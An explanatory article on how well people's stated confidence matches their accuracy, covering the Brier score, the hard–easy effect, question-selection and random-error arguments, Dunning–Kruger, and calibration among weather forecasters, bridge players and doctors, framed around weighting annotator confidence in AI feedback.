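# Human calibration across domains, and the use of stated confidence in feedback to AI

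## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. If a person marks many answers "70% sure" and 70% of those answers are correct, they are well calibrated at that level. If only 55% are correct, they are overconfident at that level. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied calibration for decades, mostly by collecting judgments they could later check against the truth.

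The research can help people decide whom to believe. Suppose two people disagree about the same item, and one is "90% sure" while the other is "60% sure". The 90% answer should count for much more if their stated confidence can be taken at face value, but that depends on how often each has been right at that level of confidence in the past. The person who says 60% may simply be more cautious.

AI developers pay people, called annotators, to label data or compare a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two outputs. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score outputs, and developers use those scores to train the main model. Developers could also ask annotators how sure they are and give more weight to confident answers.

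### Stated confidence and the calibration curve

Stated confidence is the probability or rating a person gives for their own answer or judgment being right. Its range depends on the question. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, use the example of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Someone who picks one of the two and then states a probability should never go below 50%, because a blind guess is right half the time. If they instead judge a single statement ("absinthe is a precious stone"), the whole range from 0 to 100% makes sense. Nobody can check whether a verbal rating such as "fairly sure" is well calibrated unless the scale specifies how often answers with that rating should be right.

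To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many answers with stated probabilities and groups them by probability (60% to 69%, for example). The researcher then plots the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. A curve below the diagonal means overconfidence, and a curve above it means underconfidence.

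The overconfidence score summarizes the curve in one number, the mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A negative score indicates underconfidence. The score is easy to read, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. A person who is right on 80% of the answers marked 90%, and on 70% of an equal number marked 60%, has a score of zero despite being overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

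Measuring calibration takes more data than one might think. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe simulations of a person who says 20% where 35% would be correct and 80% where 70% would be correct. On a 100-item test, such a person could look perfectly calibrated up to half the time. The choice of items also matters. If a researcher gives many people the same few questions, one or two deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make the whole group look overconfident.

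### Two raters with the same overconfidence score

Suppose two raters each answer 100 two-choice questions. Rater A states 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and states 60% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Rater B states 75% on all 100 and gets 65 right. Both have a mean stated confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65, so both have an overconfidence score of 0.10.

A's confidence is more useful to an observer than B's. A's surer answers are right 80% of the time and A's less sure answers 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a two-choice question. B's confidence never varies, so an observer cannot use it to decide which of B's answers to trust. B lacks discrimination, the degree to which a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Meteorologists call it resolution, and psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity.

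The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome (both "rain" and "no rain"), so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives values twice those of the two-outcome form used here.

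The score is attractive partly because it rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the person states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The person controls only *q*, so their best choice is to state *q* = *p*, because overstating or understating their confidence makes the expected score worse.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. For a person who gives answers at several levels of confidence, the split is:

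```
Brier score =   c(1 − c)                    uncertainty
              + Σ (n_k / N) (f_k − c_k)²    calibration error
              − Σ (n_k / N) (c_k − c)²      resolution
```

Here *N* is the number of answers, *c* is the overall proportion correct, *f_k* is the confidence stated at level *k*, *n_k* is the number of answers at that level, and *c_k* is the proportion of them that are correct. Calibration error is the average squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy.

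Rater A's calibration error is half of (0.9 − 0.8)² plus half of (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. A's resolution is half of (0.8 − 0.65)² plus half of (0.5 − 0.65)², or 0.0225. Rater B always states the same confidence, so B's accuracy at that level is the same as B's overall accuracy, and B's resolution is zero.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
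| Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.215 | 0.2375 |

The difference between the two Brier scores comes entirely from resolution. Good calibration alone would not have helped the observer much either. A third rater who is also right 65% of the time and says "65%" on every question has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.2275, which is better than B's, but that rater's confidence is as uninformative as B's. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that training might teach people to state the base rate every time, which would make their calibration excellent but their confidence uninformative.

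Calibration error is also easier to correct than poor resolution. Recalibration means replacing a stated confidence with the accuracy actually observed when that confidence was stated. An observer who knows A's record can read A's 90% as 80% and A's 60% as 50%, which lowers A's Brier score to 0.205. Recalibration also turns B's 75% into 65%, but B's score is still 0.0225 worse than A's. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that both terms can be defined by recalibration, with calibration error as the improvement in the score from recalibrating the forecasts, and resolution as the further advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over a constant base rate.

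The split is limited because the uncertainty term means different things in different settings. In weather forecasting, it depends on how often it rains. When people choose their own answers and then say how sure they are, *c* is their accuracy, so the term measures how much they know. A's and B's scores are easy to compare because A and B know equally much, but a Brier score that mixes a difference in knowledge with a difference in confidence is harder to read. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that the method requires sorting probabilities into bins, that its estimates of the components are biased, and that the size of a component is often hard to interpret.

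Psychologists therefore often measure discrimination separately. One way is to correlate confidence with accuracy, but Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that this correlation also depends on a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. They describe a measure that avoids this problem, the area under the type 2 ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from one person has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, with ties counting half. It is about 0.66 for rater A and 0.5, or chance level, for rater B. The measure needs only an ordering of confidence levels, so it also works with verbal scales.

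### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" can mean more than a positive overconfidence score. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three meanings in the research literature. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes that five quiz answers were right when only three were. Overplacement is thinking that one did better relative to others than one did. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are, say, 98% sure contains the length of a river. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside such ranges, when only 2% should have.

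Researchers have often assumed that all three have the same cause. To test this, Moore and Healy measured them together. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes of easy, medium or hard difficulty, and asked them to assign a probability to each possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71 out of ten, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points but underplaced themselves by 1.36 points relative to the other participant. On the easy quizzes, where the average was 8.86, they instead underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between overestimation and overplacement was −0.64.

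Moore and Healy attribute the reversal to people having imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. Their estimates of both are therefore biased toward what they expected beforehand, and the estimate for others is more biased. For example, someone who expected to get five questions right on a quiz but found it very hard might guess that they got two right and others got three. If their true score was one, they overestimated it while also believing they were below average.

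Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty, following neither pattern. The students gave about 90% probability to ranges that contained the actual score only 73% of the time. The two researchers acknowledge that the explanation above does little to account for this.

Evidence about one form of overconfidence is therefore poor evidence about another. A finding that most drivers think themselves better than average (overplacement on an easy task) gives no reason to expect that drivers overrate their absolute skill. Similarly, an annotator who claims to be better than other annotators is not claiming to be 90% sure of a label. The most common research method asks people how sure they are of their answer to a single two-choice question. On such a question, being too sure of having got it right is the same as being too sure of the truth, so the overconfidence score mixes overestimation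 with overprecision.

### Transfer

Transfer means that a relation between confidence and accuracy measured in one setting also holds for another task, person, group or time. Whether it occurs depends a good deal on what one wants to transfer.

Suppose rater A moves to an easier batch of 100 questions, again says 90% on 50 and 60% on 50, and now gets 48 and 35 right. A's average confidence is still 75%, but accuracy has risen to 83%, so the overconfidence score has changed sign, to −0.08. Discrimination has changed little, as A's surer answers are right 26 percentage points more often than the others, compared with 30 before. Real people adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions, but too little, which produces the hard–easy effect (overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones).

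Recalibrating A based on the old batch would make A's calibration worse on the new one. Reading A's 90% as 80% and A's 60% as 50% raises the calibration error on the new batch from 0.0068 to 0.0328. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore limited recalibration to cases where the items with known answers are about as difficult as the items that matter. They also passed on the statistician Leonard Savage's warning that an expert who suspects someone is correcting their probabilities may start to adjust them in advance.

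Discrimination also depends on the task, although it seems the most likely to carry over from one task to another. People who are purely guessing are right only by chance, so they cannot tell which of their answers are right. The same person will therefore tend to show better discrimination on an easy task than on a hard one. Fleming and Lau favour a measure called metacognitive efficiency, which compares the discrimination in a person's confidence ratings with the most that their task performance would allow. A value of 1 is ideal. This only partly corrects for performance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and found that many still depended strongly on task performance. All 17 gave consistent results across two halves of the same data, but most had poor reliability when the same people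 took another test. It is therefore hard to establish whether discrimination transfers between tasks. A weak correlation between two tasks may reflect a noisy measure, and a strong one may arise, as *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* cautions, merely because the same people are good at both.

*Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) describes confidence as an inference from cues, such as how quickly an answer came or how much related information came to mind. These cues can track accuracy well in one task and mislead in another, which is a reason to expect miscalibration even without measurement problems.

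Comparing confidence between people is a separate problem, and the 90% and the 60% at the start are an example. A's 90% answers are right more often than A's 60% answers, but they may not be right more often than someone else's 60% answers. On the original batch, A is right only 80% of the time at 90% confidence, so a cautious rater who says 60% and is right 85% of the time deserves more weight. Such differences are common. In a listening experiment from 1961 that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, four people each rated their confidence on 1,200 trials, and only one was even remotely well calibrated. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early remark about how people express confidence: "Some observers are nearly always quite or fairly confident ..."

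With enough checked answers from each rater, an observer can correct for this and then apply a pooling rule, such as weighting each answer by the logarithm of its odds. Checking is difficult in RLHF because there is usually no answer key when an annotator prefers one essay to another. A developer who wanted to know how often that annotator is right when "90% sure" would have to measure it on items with known answers, then assume that the result also holds for items without them.

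## General-knowledge quizzes and the hard–easy effect

Much of the early evidence on calibration came from general-knowledge quizzes, because researchers can look up the answer to every question. A person reads a question such as "Which country has the larger population, Finland or Zambia?", picks one of the two answers, and states a confidence between 50% and 100%.

People who take these quizzes tend to be overconfident. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), answers given at 70% confidence are typically right about 60% of the time, and answers given at 90% about 75% of the time. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) found that, across several question formats, answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, yet participants were willing to stake money on them. At that error rate, risking more than $4 to win $1 loses money on average.

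In the same year, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed how much the error depends on the difficulty of the questions. In one of their experiments, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and got only 53% right. According to Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people in this series of experiments were 65 to 70% confident when they were right about half the time. The gap narrowed on easier questions and reversed on very easy ones, where people were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the point where overconfidence changes to underconfidence at about 75% correct, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff later cited it as about 80%.

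This is called the hard–easy effect, and it means that a person's overconfidence score depends partly on how hard the quiz was. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about the cause, and some think most of the effect comes from the way researchers measure it.

### Biased search and the weight of evidence

Koriat and colleagues argued that people are overconfident because they settle on an answer and then search their memories for reasons to believe it, neglecting the reasons against. In their test, overconfidence shrank somewhat when people had to write down reasons against the answer they had chosen. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, later proposed a more detailed version, in which a person first notices which option feels more familiar, then uses that option as a cue for searching memory, and so builds an explanation of why it is true.

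People are underconfident on easy quizzes, which biased search does not easily explain. If people always look for evidence that supports their answers, they should be overconfident at every level of difficulty.

Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed that people attend mostly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, rather than its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how credible the writer is. This bias would make people overconfident when striking evidence is unreliable and underconfident when modest evidence is reliable. Griffin and Tversky asked people to compare US states on population, voting rate and level of education. The answers were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, and average confidence was higher than accuracy on all three topics. Many people have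 a vivid impression of which of two states is better educated, but in this experiment such impressions were no more accurate than guessing.

### Questions chosen to be tricky

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed the miscalibration to the quiz. They argued that a person who cannot recall an answer relies on a cue. Asked which of two German cities is larger, for example, a person may know that only one of them has a football team in the top national league. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was the larger one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned this pattern from experience will state about 90% confidence and will be well calibrated over many randomly chosen pairs.

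Quiz writers do not choose pairs of cities at random. Whether New York or Rome is farther north makes a better quiz question than whether Berlin or Rome is, because almost everyone gets the New York question wrong. If a quiz has too many questions like the New York one, the cues people rely on fail more often than they do in ordinary life. People's confidence still reflects how well those cues usually work, so people look overconfident.

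Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. For one set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. The other set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. On the general-knowledge set, the students were 66.7% confident on average and 52.9% correct, an overconfidence score of 0.138. On the city set, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct, a score of −0.009.

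The researchers also warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a prize for the best performance. The warning had no detectable effect, and the prize, if anything, made students slightly more overconfident. Changing the questions had a much larger effect. In a second experiment with 97 new students and a new random sample of 21 cities, overconfidence was again small on the city pairs (0.02 to 0.04, depending on the response scale) and large on the general-knowledge questions (0.14 to 0.16).

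Griffin and Tversky replied that the city questions were easier. Students answered 72% of them correctly, compared with 53% of the general-knowledge questions, so the hard–easy effect alone might account for the difference in overconfidence. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked out 50 city questions that matched the general-knowledge set in difficulty, and the students were just as overconfident on those. This shows that there is nothing special about cities as a topic, but it does little to settle the argument with Griffin and Tversky, because choosing city pairs on which students did badly makes the set both hard and unrepresentative.

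### Random error

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed out that a person can look miscalibrated just because the numbers they write down are noisy. For example, a person might feel 65% sure of 100 answers, 75% sure of another 100 and 85% sure of another 100, and be right at exactly those rates. But the number they write down is 10 points too high a quarter of the time and 10 points too low another quarter.

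The 25 answers marked 95% then all have an 85% chance of being right, so this person looks overconfident at the top of the scale. The 25 marked 55% all have a 65% chance, so the same person looks underconfident at the bottom. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%. The calibration curve is tilted only because the researcher sorted the answers by stated confidence, which is noisy.

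Erev and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how they were sorted. People looked overconfident when the researchers sorted judgments by stated probability and worked out how often the events occurred, but underconfident when the researchers sorted events by objective probability and averaged the stated probabilities. Both calculations are correct, but a psychologist who sees only one result may invent a bias to explain it.

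### Scale ends, linear dependency and regression

Juslin and colleagues extended this kind of argument to the hard–easy effect. They described three artefacts, each of which can make overconfidence fall as accuracy rises and turn into underconfidence near 75% accuracy, even if nobody's judgement is biased.

Scale-end effects arise because confidence has to lie between 50 and 100%. The overconfidence score therefore cannot be negative on a quiz where people get half the answers right, or positive on one where they get them all right. At the ends of the scale, random error can only lower the rating of a person who feels certain and only raise that of a person who is guessing. In the extreme case, where people scattered their ratings evenly over the scale whatever the question, mean confidence would be 75% on every quiz, giving an overconfidence score of 0.25 at 50% correct, zero at 75% and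 −0.25 at 100%.

Real ratings are much less noisy than that. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of response error to almost 40,000 answers from their laboratory and estimated an error variance of 0.02, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. With that much noise, the ends of the scale alone would produce a score of about 0.06 on a quiz with 50% correct and −0.06 on a quiz with 100% correct.

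Linear dependency comes from using the same measurement twice. Researchers plot the overconfidence score against accuracy, but accuracy is already part of the score. If luck raises the measured accuracy of some group of answers, it lowers the overconfidence score by exactly the same amount. Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented units, which could be four people or four quiz topics:

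| Unit | True confidence | True accuracy | Error in measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

All four units are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. They differ only in the error in their measured accuracy, which is 0.05, about what a few lucky or unlucky questions would cause. Even so, measured accuracy and measured overconfidence correlate at −1.00, and a line through the points crosses zero overconfidence at 75% correct. Errors in measuring confidence would weaken the correlation, but they are usually smaller, because a few trick questions can change accuracy substantially while barely changing average confidence.

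Klayman and colleagues (1999) found a simple way to correct for luck by splitting the questions in two. They used one half to measure how hard each topic was and the other half to measure overconfidence, so luck on one half was unrelated to luck on the other. When they did this for eight topics, they no longer found a significant hard–easy effect.

Regression effects would remain even if every quiz had unlimited questions. Suppose people are 70% confident about both capital cities and rivers, but get 80% right on capitals and 60% right on rivers. On average, their confidence matches their accuracy. But once a researcher sorts the topics by accuracy, they look overconfident on the hard topic and underconfident on the easy one. This happens whenever confidence and accuracy are less than perfectly correlated across topics or people.

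Juslin and colleagues distinguish regression caused by measurement error from regression of this lasting kind, which they concede is a more genuine effect that would show up again in a new sample. They object only to calling it a bias in how people process information. If biased search were the cause, people would have to start looking for contrary evidence once a quiz got easier than 75% correct, which they doubt. The objection is fair as psychology, but it matters less to someone who has to use the ratings, because people who are too sure of their answers about rivers will be too sure again next time, whatever the reason.

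### How much of the effect is left

To see how much of the evidence these arguments could explain, Juslin and colleagues collected the results of two-choice general-knowledge studies that used the 50–100% scale. They counted a set of questions as representative only if a study's researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and sampled from it at random.

| Average across samples | Selected questions (95 samples) | Representative questions (35 samples) |
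|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proportion correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Confidence was the same in both columns, and only accuracy differed. Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect this if quiz writers favour questions on which good cues fail. Juslin and colleagues could also answer the objection about difficulty by comparing selected and representative sets on which people did equally badly. At 65% correct, the overconfidence score was 0.10 for selected questions and 0.05 for representative ones. So the way researchers choose questions matters even at equal difficulty, but random sampling did not remove overconfidence from the hard sets. Scale-end noise of the size they estimated would account for only about half of the remaining 0.05.

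They then measured how steeply overconfidence fell as accuracy rose. For the selected samples the slope was −0.72, so the overconfidence score was 0.072 lower when accuracy was 10 percentage points higher. For the representative samples it was −0.53. They could apply corrections only to 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, which had an uncorrected slope of −0.63. The slope was −0.41 after correcting for scale ends, −0.42 after splitting the questions, and −0.20 after doing both, which was no longer statistically significant.

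Juslin and colleagues concluded that the hard–easy effect nearly disappears, which is a bit stronger than the data support. The 95% interval around the last slope runs from about −0.47 to 0.07, so it includes both no effect and an effect almost as large as the uncorrected one in the wider set of representative samples. They also warn that applying one correction after another can compound errors.

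An earlier experiment had avoided linear dependency by design. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, knew that sorting questions by how many people got them right would exaggerate the hard–easy effect, so they fixed the difficulty in advance. Most of their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, and the rest asked about distances and historical dates. They assumed that a question was harder when its two numbers were closer together. This worked well, as their 35 participants got 81.4% of the "easy" half right and 57.8% of the "hard" half.

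The hard–easy effect persisted. Of the 12 participants with no training in calibration, 11 were overconfident on the test as a whole, but 10 were underconfident on its easy half. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also divided the rise in confidence from the hard half to the easy half by the rise in accuracy. Someone who adjusted fully would have a ratio of 1. The untrained participants averaged 0.37, and even eight people who had read the research on calibration, including the two authors, averaged 0.60.

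Linear dependency cannot explain these ratios. A defender of Gigerenzer's account could still argue that someone comparing two cities does not know how close their populations are. Normally reliable cues fail most often on close pairs, so the hard half is unrepresentative in the same way as a tricky quiz. This seems plausible, and it would make the effect a case of the lasting kind of regression. It would also mean that people cannot avoid the effect by trying harder, because the question does not contain the information they would need.

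In 2009, Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how little the effect reveals about its causes. Write *d* for the proportion correct on a test and *f* for the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is *f* − *d*. The hard–easy effect is a negative covariance between *d* and *f* − *d* across tests, which works out as:

```
cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [ sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d) ]
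```

This is negative whenever sd(*f*) × corr(*d*, *f*) is smaller than sd(*d*), so the effect appears unless mean confidence rises by at least one point for every point of accuracy. A person who fills in confidence ratings without reading the questions will show it, since the correlation is then zero. A perfect judge usually will too. Suppose someone correctly says 75% on every question of two 20-question tests and gets 17 right on one and 13 right on the other. The scores are −0.10 and +0.10, because luck changed the accuracy in a way the person could not foresee.

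Merkle then asked how noisy a judge's ratings would have to be for the effect to disappear. If the chances of being right are spread evenly between 50 and 100%, the noise would need a variance of at least 0.167. Estimates from real data range from 0.015 to 0.03. Merkle concluded that realistic judges show the effect on practically all realistic tests, so its presence cannot support one theory of confidence over another.

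This applies to the presence of the effect, not its size. Merkle's tests differ in difficulty only by chance, through which questions appear and which of them the judge gets right, and these chance differences shrink as tests get longer. With 250 questions, chance would typically move a person's accuracy by about 3 percentage points, far less than the gap of more than 20 points between Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two halves.

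The argument about random error is also unresolved. Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt showed that the error term in the model used by Juslin and colleagues can absorb systematic biases as well as noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that people have no bias. Olsson, Juslin and Winman replied, and both sides noted that the estimated noise is large.

More recent work has shifted from average overconfidence to discrimination. Koriat (2018) brought together 16 experiments with two-choice questions from several subjects. Higher confidence went with right answers on questions that most people answer correctly, but with wrong answers on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat concluded that people have no general ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and that confidence and accuracy usually rise together because most test questions are ones people tend to get right. The results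 also fit the idea that confidence rests on a rule of thumb suited to ordinary surroundings.

The evidence therefore supports fairly well the claim by Gigerenzer and colleagues that people show little overconfidence on average when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar domain. Researchers still do not know whether some bias in memory or reasoning adds to the error on hard questions, and they cannot find out from the hard–easy effect. Koriat's finding is more worrying for an observer, who can correct for overconfidence on a tricky set by reading every rating a little lower, but this does not help if the surest answers are the most likely to be wrong.

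### The Dunning–Kruger effect

The same statistics apply to a better-known claim from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), that people who lack the skills to do well also lack the skills to recognise that they are doing badly. Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they ranked against others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

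Regression produces much of this pattern without any such double burden. Suppose that everyone has the same modest insight into their own ability, so that guesses average the 60th percentile and rise by only 0.3 points for each point of actual rank. The bottom quarter, with an average rank of 12.5, will guess about 49 and overrate itself by 36 points. The top quarter, with an average rank of 87.5, will guess about 71 and underrate itself by 16. Linear dependency adds to the pattern, since a student who has bad luck on the test both drops into the bottom quarter and appears to have overestimated.

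Krueger and Mueller (2002) made essentially this argument, combining regression with people's general tendency to think themselves above average. The main question is whether weak performers judge themselves less accurately than regression would predict. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared the self-rated and measured intelligence of 929 people and found little sign that low scorers' estimates were less closely related to their ability. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), however, used large samples and tests of grammar and logic, and found that low performers were worse at telling whether an answer was right. A weaker version of the original claim may therefore be true. This would not be very surprising, since people tend to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on tasks they find hard.

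### Corrections learned at the wrong difficulty

Whichever explanation of the hard–easy effect is right, an observer who learns to correct people's confidence using questions of one difficulty will correct it wrongly on questions of another, as in the invented example of rater A.

Suppose an observer had seen only the Konstanz students' general-knowledge answers, noted an overconfidence score of 0.138, and subtracted 13.8 percentage points from every confidence level they stated. On the city questions, this would lower their average confidence from 70.8% to 57.0%, although they were right 71.7% of the time. The adjustment would increase the error from 0.9 points to 14.7.

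Recalibrating each level of confidence separately does no better. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that when the students said "100%", they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge set and 90.8% of the time on the city set. An observer who applied the general-knowledge figure to the city set would put the odds that such an answer was right at less than 3 to 1, when they were almost 10 to 1. An observer who had learned from the city set that the students need hardly any correction would have trusted them far too much on the general-knowledge set.

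The two Konstanz sets differ in how the researchers chose the questions as well as in difficulty. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment, both halves came from the same pool. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their untrained participants would be best calibrated on a test with about 78% correct. Combined with the ratio of 0.37, this implies an overconfidence score of about 0.13 on questions that people get 58% right, and about −0.02 on questions they get 81% right. Subtracting 13 points from every stated confidence would remove the overconfidence on the hard questions but leave people underconfident by about 0.15 on the easy ones.

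Even if the effect were entirely an artefact, the correction would fail. Unit 2 in the table above looked overconfident by 0.05 only because of bad luck with the questions. Its expected accuracy on the next quiz is back at 75%, so an observer who subtracts 0.05 from its confidence will make it underconfident by 0.05.

People have the same trouble when they correct themselves. After every 50 questions, the Konstanz students estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge set, their estimates were only about one answer too low, even though their confidence in the individual answers was much too high. On the city set, their estimates were about nine answers too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the students relied on their experience of earlier quizzes, which made their estimates fairly accurate for a typical quiz but too low for randomly chosen questions.

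Training may work in a similar way. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Calibration improved, mostly after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. When 15 of these people later took the 500-question test, they were better calibrated than either the untrained participants or the researchers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this showed greater skill. The trained group had scored about 67% in their last round of training and about 68% on the new test, so they may have been better calibrated only because the new questions happened to be about as hard as the ones they had practised on. Their confidence followed changes in difficulty no better than untrained people's did.

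## Weather forecasters, bridge players, doctors and security officials

Quiz experiments mostly test students, on questions they have no particular reason to know about. Some professionals are well calibrated in their own field, where they have judged similar cases for years. Others are at least as overconfident as the students, despite similar experience.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

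Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. Lichtenstein and colleagues report figures that the US Weather Bureau collected across the country from April 1967 to March 1968. In more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probability of rain or snow differed from the observed frequency by only 3 percentage points on average. For the most distant period, the average difference was 5 points. Forecasters allowed for the greater difficulty of predicting weather further ahead by giving fewer high probabilities for later periods.

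Earlier forecasters were less well calibrated. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts of precipitation, and their probabilities were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they were hedging, since people complain more about getting wet without an umbrella than about carrying one unnecessarily. In a set of 4,138 forecasts published in 1962, the probabilities were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, so the forecasters were overconfident both when they expected rain and when they did not.

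Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler described two more studies in 1974. In one, forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle gave 7,188 probabilities of rain for the following day, half before seeing the output of a computer system and half after. They overestimated the chance of rain, much as the Salt Lake City forecasters had. In the other, two forecasters gave a middle estimate of the next day's high temperature and the probability that the true value would fall within a narrow range around it. Their 241 probabilities were consistently too high.

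Murphy gave Lichtenstein and colleagues two reasons for the Weather Bureau's better results. Forecasters had gained experience with probabilities over the years, and the Bureau's data came from their daily work. Some of the other data came from experiments, or from events for which forecasters did not usually state probabilities. Experience cannot fully explain the difference, because the Great Falls and Seattle study appeared six years after the Bureau finished collecting its figures. Forecasters may be well calibrated mainly on the kinds of forecasts they routinely make.

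The results also depend on whether a trace of precipitation counts as rain. In Hartford, Connecticut, forecasters made 3,174 six-hour forecasts and 2,936 twelve-hour forecasts, but it was unclear whether they meant to include traces. Their six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated if traces count, but too high if they don't. Their twelve-hour probabilities were too low if traces count, and very well calibrated if they don't.

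Bridge players also have a reputation for good calibration, but only at the top level. In contract bridge, two pairs of players hold an auction, after which one player, the declarer, has to win at least a certain number of rounds, called tricks, to "make the contract". Everyone at the table knows the result within minutes. Gideon Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, asked players at the end of the auction how likely the declarer was to make the contract. Experts were well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

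Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 players at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 predictions. Declarers made only about 75% of the many contracts that players rated certain or almost certain, and as many as 40% of those rated impossible or very unlikely. Random error in the ratings could explain some of this. Each player made only about 12 predictions, too few to tell whether any individual was well calibrated.

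Krawczyk and Wilamowski found no support for two simple explanations of the amateurs' errors, wishful thinking and lack of effort. A declarer wants to make the contract and the opponents want it to fail, so wishful thinking should make the declarer's predictions higher than the opponents', but they were very similar on average. To test for lack of effort, the researchers varied the payments. At two tournaments, three randomly chosen players each received 100 złoty (about 23 euros) just for taking part. At the other two, three players received up to 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores. Paying for accuracy made no detectable difference, although the researchers concede that the sums may have been too small and that players may have been trying hard anyway.

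### Doctors and security officials

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981) studied doctors at an outpatient clinic who estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients they were treating, all of whom had a cough. The doctors overestimated this probability. The usually cited figure, which appears in the blog post *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, is that when doctors were 88% confident on average, only about 20% of the patients had pneumonia.

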